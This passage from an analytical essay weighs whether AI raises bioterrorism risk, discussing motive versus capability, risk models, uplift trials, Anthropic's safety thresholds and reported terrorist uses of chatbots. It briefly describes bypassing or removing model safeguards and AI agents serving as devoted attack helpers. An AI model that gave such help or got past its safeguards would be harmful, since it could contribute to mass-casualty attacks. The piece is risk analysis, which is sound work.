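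The evidence that many terrorists are well educated seems to count against Amodei's claim that ability and motive are negatively correlated. He answers in a footnote that even if they are, the people who succeed at an attack requiring great ability will be highly able. This would explain the many graduates in Bergen and Pandey's sample of successful attackers. It works less well for Gambetta and Hertog's 335 extremists, whom they did not select for success, although an engineering degree is far from the skills Amodei has in mind. Readers of Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) could easily have missed this point, because its excerpt on terrorism opens with the sentence about educated terrorists as though it were part of the threat, and omits that Amodei was answering an objection.

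Amodei predicts that once attacks require less skill, people who have the motive but now lack the skill will begin to carry them out, as they already do with crimes such as school shootings. The comparison shows that such people exist, but also that they are rare, since almost everyone who could commit such a crime never does.

He calls this gap between what people could do and what they choose to do "the best objection" to his view. Biological attacks might infect the attacker, are hard to aim at particular people, and don't suit the military fantasies of many violent individuals. Most disturbed people may also lack the patience for months of work, even with a model guiding them. This point about patience is close to Gwern's remark that an effective plan would "spoil the fun", and Khan's impatience illustrates it well.

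Amodei considers this a flimsy protection. Ideological terrorists can be patient, as the September 11 hijackers were, and one attacker is enough, even if the motive is rare. He also observes that the kinds of murder people commit can change without any new technology. Serial killing was common in the 1970s and 1980s, and mass shootings became more common later. If so, the fact that hardly anyone has used a method is weak evidence that nobody will. Amodei thinks a biological attack is unlikely to happen as soon as one becomes widely possible, but he thinks the risk of a major attack is serious over a few years with millions of people able to try.

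In reply, Zvi accepts that capable attackers are rare and that most of those who try are inept, but he points out that the harm from attacks has a heavy tail. The first success could be a catastrophe, and by then nobody could recall an open-weight model. He also draws some comfort from the same facts, because although anyone determined enough can get around a model's safeguards, most bad actors won't make the effort. For now, he thinks it helps just to make misuse annoying.

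### Attackers who weigh costs and benefits

Abi Olvera of the Golden Gate Institute for AI is also reassuring, but she starts from the opposite view of terrorists. For *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* (2026), she interviewed biosecurity professionals with decades of laboratory experience. They told her that biological weapons are hard to make, and she adds that they are bad weapons because attackers can't time or aim them, or protect their own side without revealing the plan. People who want to cause harm "still follow a cost-benefit logic", she writes, so they choose something cheaper and more predictable. AI makes the alternatives easier too, which leaves attackers little reason to switch.

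Olvera's argument applies the strategic model to the choice of weapon. Gwern rejects that model's premise because he thinks terrorists routinely pass over cheap, effective methods. Evidence for Olvera's view of attackers is therefore evidence against Gwern's, so the two arguments can't simply be added together to give more reassurance. They could still be right about different people. A movement with supporters to protect has good reason to avoid a weapon it can't control, but someone who wants to kill as many people as possible has little reason to. Even for attackers who do weigh costs and benefits, Olvera's argument doesn't rule out that AI will make their ordinary attacks more effective.

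Her other point, that the work is difficult, doesn't depend on what attackers are thinking, but experts disagree about how many people could do it. One expert's assumptions imply that 6,000 to 10,000 people at American universities have the skills and equipment to misuse a viral genome. Another expert estimated 40 to 70, partly because he thought it much harder to work in secret. Olvera also lists developments that could overturn her conclusion, including automated laboratories that require less skill and economic upheaval that leaves more people wanting revenge.

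### Multiplying the factors

Some simple arithmetic shows how motive and ability combine. Suppose that 10,000 people are prepared to use violence in a given year. A share $m$ of them want to kill on a mass scale, a share $p$ of those persist long enough to make a serious attempt, and a share $s$ of the attempts succeed. Then

$$\text{expected attacks} = 10{,}000 \times m \times p \times s.$$

The numbers in this table are invented.

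| Case | Want mass killing ($m$) | Persist ($p$) | Succeed ($s$) | Expected attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 1% | 10% | 1% | 0.1 |
| AI raises success tenfold | 1% | 10% | 10% | 1 |
| Rarer motive, without AI | 0.01% | 10% | 1% | 0.001 |
| Rarer motive, AI raises success tenfold | 0.01% | 10% | 10% | 0.01 |

If the motive is a hundred times rarer, attacks are too, but AI still multiplies them by ten. Someone who thinks that motive is the bottleneck may be right that the total is small, but would be wrong to conclude that uplift makes no difference. A small total may still be intolerable. If each successful attack killed a million people, 0.01 successful attacks a year would mean 10,000 expected deaths a year.

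The formula works only if each share is measured among people who have already passed the previous step. For example, a trial might find that AI raises volunteers' success rate from 1% to 10%. If would-be mass killers are too disorganised to use the help well and their rate rises only to 2%, the number of attacks in the table's first case rises from 0.1 to 0.2, rather than to 1.

AI could also keep people from giving up. If the share who persisted rose from 10% to 30% along with the tenfold rise in the success rate, 30 people would make a serious attempt instead of 10, and the expected number of attacks would be 3. But the 20 extra people would probably be less able than the 10 who would have persisted anyway. If only 2% of the extra people succeeded, the expected number would be 1.4.

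Luca Righetti built a real model of this kind for GovAI, a research organisation, in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025). It covers individuals and very small groups who engineer a virus to start an epidemic. Righetti estimates that a future AI able to coach people through both the laboratory work and the planning, with no new safeguards, would raise the share of science and engineering graduates who could make such a virus from about 1% to 11%. For laboratory biologists with doctorates, the share would rise from 20% to 40%. The proportional increase is larger for the group that starts with less skill, as the first LessWrong commenter suspected.

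In the model, AI raises the yearly chance of an epidemic from 0.15% to about 1%, and expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. The 90% range for the chance with AI is wide, from 0.15% to 13%. Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong records reviewed the model, and their median estimates rose from 0.1% to 0.6%.

Righetti gets these results even though he assumes that the motive is extremely rare. In his model, fewer than one in a million biologists with the necessary skills attempts an attack in a given year. One attack in five starts an epidemic, so a 1% yearly chance of an epidemic implies roughly one attack every 20 years with AI, compared with one about every 130 years without it.

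Part of the increase comes from Righetti's assumption that AI also doubles the rate at which people without biology doctorates try. A rough recalculation from his rounded inputs suggests that without this doubling, the risk would rise about fourfold instead of sevenfold. He also assumes that trained biologists are ten times as likely to try as science graduates, which seems to reverse Amodei's negative correlation. Righetti and Amodei can both be right if many unskilled people want to cause mass death but don't try because they expect to fail. In that case, attempts should increase as AI makes success seem more likely.

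According to *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released*, sufficiently capable open-weight models would raise the yearly chance of a pandemic as lethal as COVID-19 by somewhat more than 0.1%. This estimate depends heavily on the number of "at-least-slightly-competent bioterrorists", which nobody knows. The paper also says that media coverage of early incidents might draw potential terrorists' attention to AI-assisted attacks.

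Scott Alexander, in *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an August 2026 post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, treats more frequent attacks as a reason for reassurance. He notes that the median recorded bioterrorism incident outside state programmes killed nobody. He expects AI to make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, so the first AI-assisted attack would probably be small, and governments would react before a large one. He admits that attacks might be so rare, and AI progress so fast, that a large attack comes without a smaller one as warning, but he thinks it more likely that AI will make attacks more common as well as deadlier.

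This reassurance is weaker when the motive is rarer. At Righetti's rate of one attack every twenty years, the chance of seeing one within any three years is only about 14%. Smaller attacks are more common and might be enough of a warning, but we can't infer from the median incident that the first successful AI-assisted attack will be small. Zvi argues that it may be large because of the heavy tail.

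### AI agents as devoted helpers

A natural inference from Gwern's and Amodei's arguments is that AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, could stand in for scarce fanatics, though neither writer raises the possibility. In the appendix to *Terrorism Is Not Effective*, Gwern wonders how the shortage of fanatics might end but doesn't mention AI assistants. Amodei compares future AI systems that follow instructions to a country of mercenaries and asks whether terrorists could use some of them, but he is mainly worried about the skill they would give an average person.

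An AI agent doesn't get bored or skim money from the budget. Fatah's leaders are said to have disbanded Black September by getting its members to start families they wouldn't want to lose, and nothing like that would work on software. Someone who uses agents instead of recruits has to trust fewer people, so the police have fewer potential informers. Khan's complaint that learning takes time matters less if an agent already has the skill.

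There are also reasons to doubt these fears. An agent helps with an attack only if its safeguards fail or someone has removed them, and Amodei himself describes current models as unpredictable and difficult to control, so an attacker would have trouble relying on one's devotion. A company that hosts a model can monitor its users, though nobody can monitor a downloaded copy in the same way. Laboratory work still requires people, at least until automated laboratories become common. Someone also has to want to attack. If Gwern is right that people become terrorists for companionship, handing the work to software would remove much of the appeal, except perhaps for a lonely person who finds companionship in the software.

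## What trials and real cases show about AI help for attackers

Experiments can test part of this disagreement. Researchers can give some people a chatbot and others only the internet, set both groups the same task, and compare the results. Two public studies have done this for biological weapons, one with written plans and the other with laboratory work.

### Writing a plan

The RAND study that LessWrong users argued about tested models from the summer of 2023, so it is now mostly of historical interest. Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, had twelve teams of three researchers play attackers, such as a doomsday cult or a domestic terrorist group, and write a plan for a biological attack. Each team had seven weeks, and each member could work up to 80 hours. Four teams had only the internet, and eight also had one of two language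 models. Experts rated every plan from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless), once for its biology ($b$) and once for its operational side ($o$). The final score was $\sqrt{b \times o}$, so a strong operation couldn't fully make up for unworkable biology.

The plans scored an average of 3.5 without AI and 3.3 with it, and none was good enough to carry out. If AI made no difference, a gap in scores at least that large would still arise by chance 64% of the time. But twelve teams are too few to rule out a sizeable effect. A rough calculation from the published scores gives a 95% range from 1.2 points worse with AI to 0.8 points better. One of the models also refused many questions, so the study partly measured that model's safeguards.

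Mouton and colleagues added three teams, all with AI, to see whether experience mattered. Two had operational experience but knew little about biology or language models, and they came last and third from last among the fifteen. AI clearly didn't bring them up to the level of the others. But no similar team worked without AI, so these two might have done even worse without it, and the LessWrong commenter who thought incompetent terrorists had more to gain could still be right. The third extra team was skilled at using language models and got the highest score, but its success seems to have come from its own reading. Its plan also skipped the formal review, which lowered the other scores by more than half a point on average. A drop that size would have moved it out of first place.

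### Working in a laboratory

Writing a plan requires little tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested 153 novices in a real laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The volunteers, mostly undergraduates, worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the methods or told them which materials to use. The study randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models of the time, without the filters that normally screen dangerous requests.

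The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Hong and colleagues had planned for a large effect, and the subject experts and experienced forecasters they surveyed expected one too.

| Share completing the core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed when planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecast | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

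Nine people finished, five without AI and four with it. With so few successes, the trial had roughly a one-in-three chance of detecting even a doubling of the odds. Still, the counts make it unlikely that AI raised the completion rate by more than about seven percentage points. Righetti, who is also a senior author of the trial, assumed a rise of ten points when he modelled the risk from a future AI, so the models of mid-2025 probably helped these volunteers less than he assumed a future AI would help attackers.

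AI looked more useful on the smaller steps. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. The AI group was also ahead on 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. They pooled the tasks and estimate that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.6. They devised this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main comparison.

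The volunteers' chats suggest why the models didn't help more. The models often recommended the wrong materials for one task, and a beginner may not know enough to notice. People who used the models heavily did no better at growing cells than people who used them little. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because watching someone work conveys tacit knowledge better than text does.

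### Volunteers and attackers

In some ways these volunteers had it easier than an attacker would. Hong and colleagues paid them by the hour, with a bonus for completing the trial, and on average they attended 37 of the 39 sessions. A recruit as impatient as Riaz Khan, who wanted to reach paradise that night, would probably have quit. The trial also gave volunteers a legal, fully equipped laboratory, and they didn't have to obtain materials, combine the tasks into one project or hide anything from the police.

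In other ways, the trial's participants faced a harder task than a real attacker would. A determined attacker can take longer than eight weeks, study at home (which the trial forbade) and look for a partner with training. The completion rate of 5% to 7% therefore can't be used to estimate how many would-be attackers would succeed.

Neither study tests Gwern's main claim, that few terrorists are trying to kill as many people as possible, because Mouton and colleagues assigned their teams a motive and Hong and colleagues paid participants to persist. The results do support his lesser claim that people without training bungle difficult projects, and they suggest that the chatbots of 2023 and 2025 did little to help. AI may affect persistence, though, since more people in the AI group started the tasks. That would matter if some would-be attackers now give up because they don't know where to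 begin.

### Test scores and newer models

The models that helped the volunteers little had already outscored experts on written tests. Hong and colleagues chose them partly for their scores on such tests, including the Virology Capabilities Test, which Götting and colleagues published in 2025. In June 2026 the heads of Google DeepMind and OpenAI warned that some AI systems answer questions about laboratory procedures better than virologists with doctorates.

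When a test question describes a failed experiment, an expert has already noticed the problem, picked out the details that matter and described them in technical language. A beginner using the model would have to do all of this, judge whether the answer was right, and then carry it out by hand.

Even if a model is excellent at its part of a project, most attempts could still fail. Suppose a project has ten steps and someone has a 70% chance of getting each one right. The chance of getting all ten right is $0.7^{10}$, or about 3%. If a model made success certain on three of the steps, the chance would rise to $0.7^7$, or about 8%. The project would still fail more than nine times out of ten, but it would succeed almost three times as often.

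Developers have since released much stronger models than those in either trial. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst case, and Anthropic's risk judgements show why. The company has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, a lower one for help with known weapons and a higher one for help with new ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June, treats Mythos 5 as having reached the lower threshold but not the higher. Anthropic called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models, and thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Fable 5, the version for general use, has extra safeguards for biology.

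In July, Anthropic also treated Claude Opus 5 as having reached the lower threshold. In September, it concluded that Claude Mythos 5.1, its most capable model at the time, was still below the higher threshold. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* examines that decision.

A model can stay below the higher threshold and still help an attacker considerably. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic has reworded that threshold from AI that could "significantly help" attackers to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. The tests may also be falling behind the models. MCNAIR found no automated test that Anthropic had introduced for the higher threshold since May.

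The lower threshold matters more for ordinary terrorists, who don't need a new weapon. Anthropic is being cautious when it treats a model as having reached this threshold. The decision doesn't prove that a beginner with the model could finish the work, but it does make the weak results of the 2025 trial poor grounds for reassurance about the models of late 2026.

### Boko Haram's use of AI

Gwern's argument depends more on how terrorists behave than on what they can do, and there is now some evidence of how they behave when a new tool might make them more effective. Antonia Juelich, a Cambridge researcher, conducted 57 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist movement. According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, they told her that both main factions had used chatbots to plan attacks, adjust tactics and work out what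 had gone wrong. Both factions had set up special AI units, and foreign jihadists had come to train selected commanders. "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy," one former fighter said, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026).

This is hard to reconcile with Gwern's picture of terrorists who won't do dull work to become more effective. One man recalled that his group had sent 200 fighters on an operation and lost 60, and said the group had learned from AI that 20 were sometimes enough. A group that reviews its failures and changes its tactics cares about results. But Boko Haram's factions are closer to guerrilla armies than to the small cells in most of Gwern's stories, so the interviews are weaker evidence about those cells.

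Other details fit the essays better. Skill with AI spread in person through existing jihadist networks, much as recruitment does. The factions also kept to conventional attacks, though some former members were open to mass-casualty weapons. Ordinary fighters generally couldn't use the tools themselves. They had to pass their questions up to commanders or the AI unit and wait for an answer, which resembles the terrorist bureaucracy Gwern describes.

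The interviews are much weaker evidence of how far AI improved the attacks. Juelich didn't measure AI's effect or claim that it enabled otherwise impossible attacks. Former members credited it with deadlier weapons and better coordination, but the foreign trainers may have passed on their own experience along with the software. She can show that the factions made a serious effort to use AI. In an AFP interview that eNCA published as *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*, she said terrorist groups had adopted AI faster and more systematically than researchers had thought.

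### Individual attackers

Jaswant Singh Chail discussed his plan to kill Queen Elizabeth II with a chatbot that he treated as his girlfriend. Police arrested him at Windsor Castle on Christmas Day 2021, and he later went to prison for treason. The case is a real example of a lonely person finding companionship in software, and it fits Gwern's view that companionship matters more than technique. But it can't show whether Chail would have given up the plan if he'd had nobody to tell.

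In a more recent case, Indian investigators allege that the main person accused over a November 2025 bombing in Delhi used ChatGPT and YouTube to learn how to make a weapon. They link him to al-Qaeda's South Asian branch. CSIS cites the charge sheet as an example of AI making inexperienced people more capable. But the charge sheet is the prosecution's account, and it does not establish whether he could have managed with YouTube alone, the source that Hong's volunteers preferred.

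Tech Against Terrorism's *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (2026) counts more than 30 public cases in which AI served as an operational assistant in terrorism or other mass violence. The cases are linked to more than 70 deaths, a little over two per case, so most can't have been mass-casualty attacks. The count is also a poor measure of uplift, because more attackers will use chatbots as the tools become common, and some would have done the same harm without them.

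The organisation, a London non-profit, also tested 27 models with almost 2,500 questions based on terrorists' real uses of AI. It judged that around a third of the responses gave usable help beyond what a web search easily finds. This counts against the view that chatbots only repeat what is easy to find. But nobody in the test tried to act on the answers, so it doesn't show how much they would help a careless or impatient person.

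### What terrorism scholars expect

Terrorism scholars disagree about how much of this is new. Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin doubt that generative AI has changed much. They wrote in May 2026 that terrorists quickly adopt new ways to communicate but stick to familiar ways of attacking. They point out that officials have warned about terrorist cyberattacks for many years, yet nobody has confidently attributed a destructive one to a terrorist organisation. They also cite the terrorism researcher Thomas Hegghammer, who thought that jihadists weren't using generative AI because they had no operational need for it.

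Juelich's interviews, published two months later, contradict Hegghammer's observation but not the broader point about weapons, since Boko Haram used AI to get more out of familiar methods. In *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, Broekaert and Clarke also object to the assumption that extremists adopt new technology quickly and skilfully. Boko Haram's factions seem to have adopted AI quickly, but they needed outside trainers to learn to use it well.

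Byman and Subrahmanian, writing for CSIS in July, expect AI to make low-level attackers modestly more competent. Many attacks fail because the attacker panics, lacks experience or gets the logistics wrong, and they doubt that AI can remove these problems. The typical attacker they describe is much like the one in Gwern's essays, but with somewhat better instructions. They add that even small improvements matter where lone attackers are already a threat or a capable group attacks often.

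On mass-casualty biological weapons, they worry most about cults and nihilistic individuals, who have no supporters to lose. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) adds that groups relying on local people for recruits, money and legitimacy have a reason to hold back even if AI removes the technical obstacles, because indiscriminate violence risks alienating those people. Like Olvera, both works explain restraint by strategy, whereas Gwern explains it by friendship and status.

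Peter Bergen is more worried. In his September 2026 article, he argues that terrorists have failed with chemical and biological weapons because the work was difficult, and that AI and synthetic biology may now make it easier. He also finds today's warnings more credible than those before the Iraq War because they come from the AI industry rather than politicians. AI executives know what their models can do, but they have no special knowledge of what terrorists want.

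In *Artificial Intelligence and Extremist Capability*, Klempner (2026) writes more broadly of the premise behind this worry, that a lack of capability has limited mass-casualty attacks more than a lack of motivation has. This is doubtful for attacks that kill dozens of people, which need little skill, but Aum Shinrikyo's failures suggest it may be right for attacks that would kill many thousands.

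We can't tell from the historical record how many groups like Aum there are. Mouton and colleagues found only 36 attacks with biological weapons among the 209,706 in the Global Terrorism Database, or about 0.02% (they mistakenly print 0.0001%). There might be so few because hardly anyone is interested, as Gwern would expect, or equally because people who were interested decided it was too hard and chose something else. In the second case, a tool that made the work easier would lead to more attempts.
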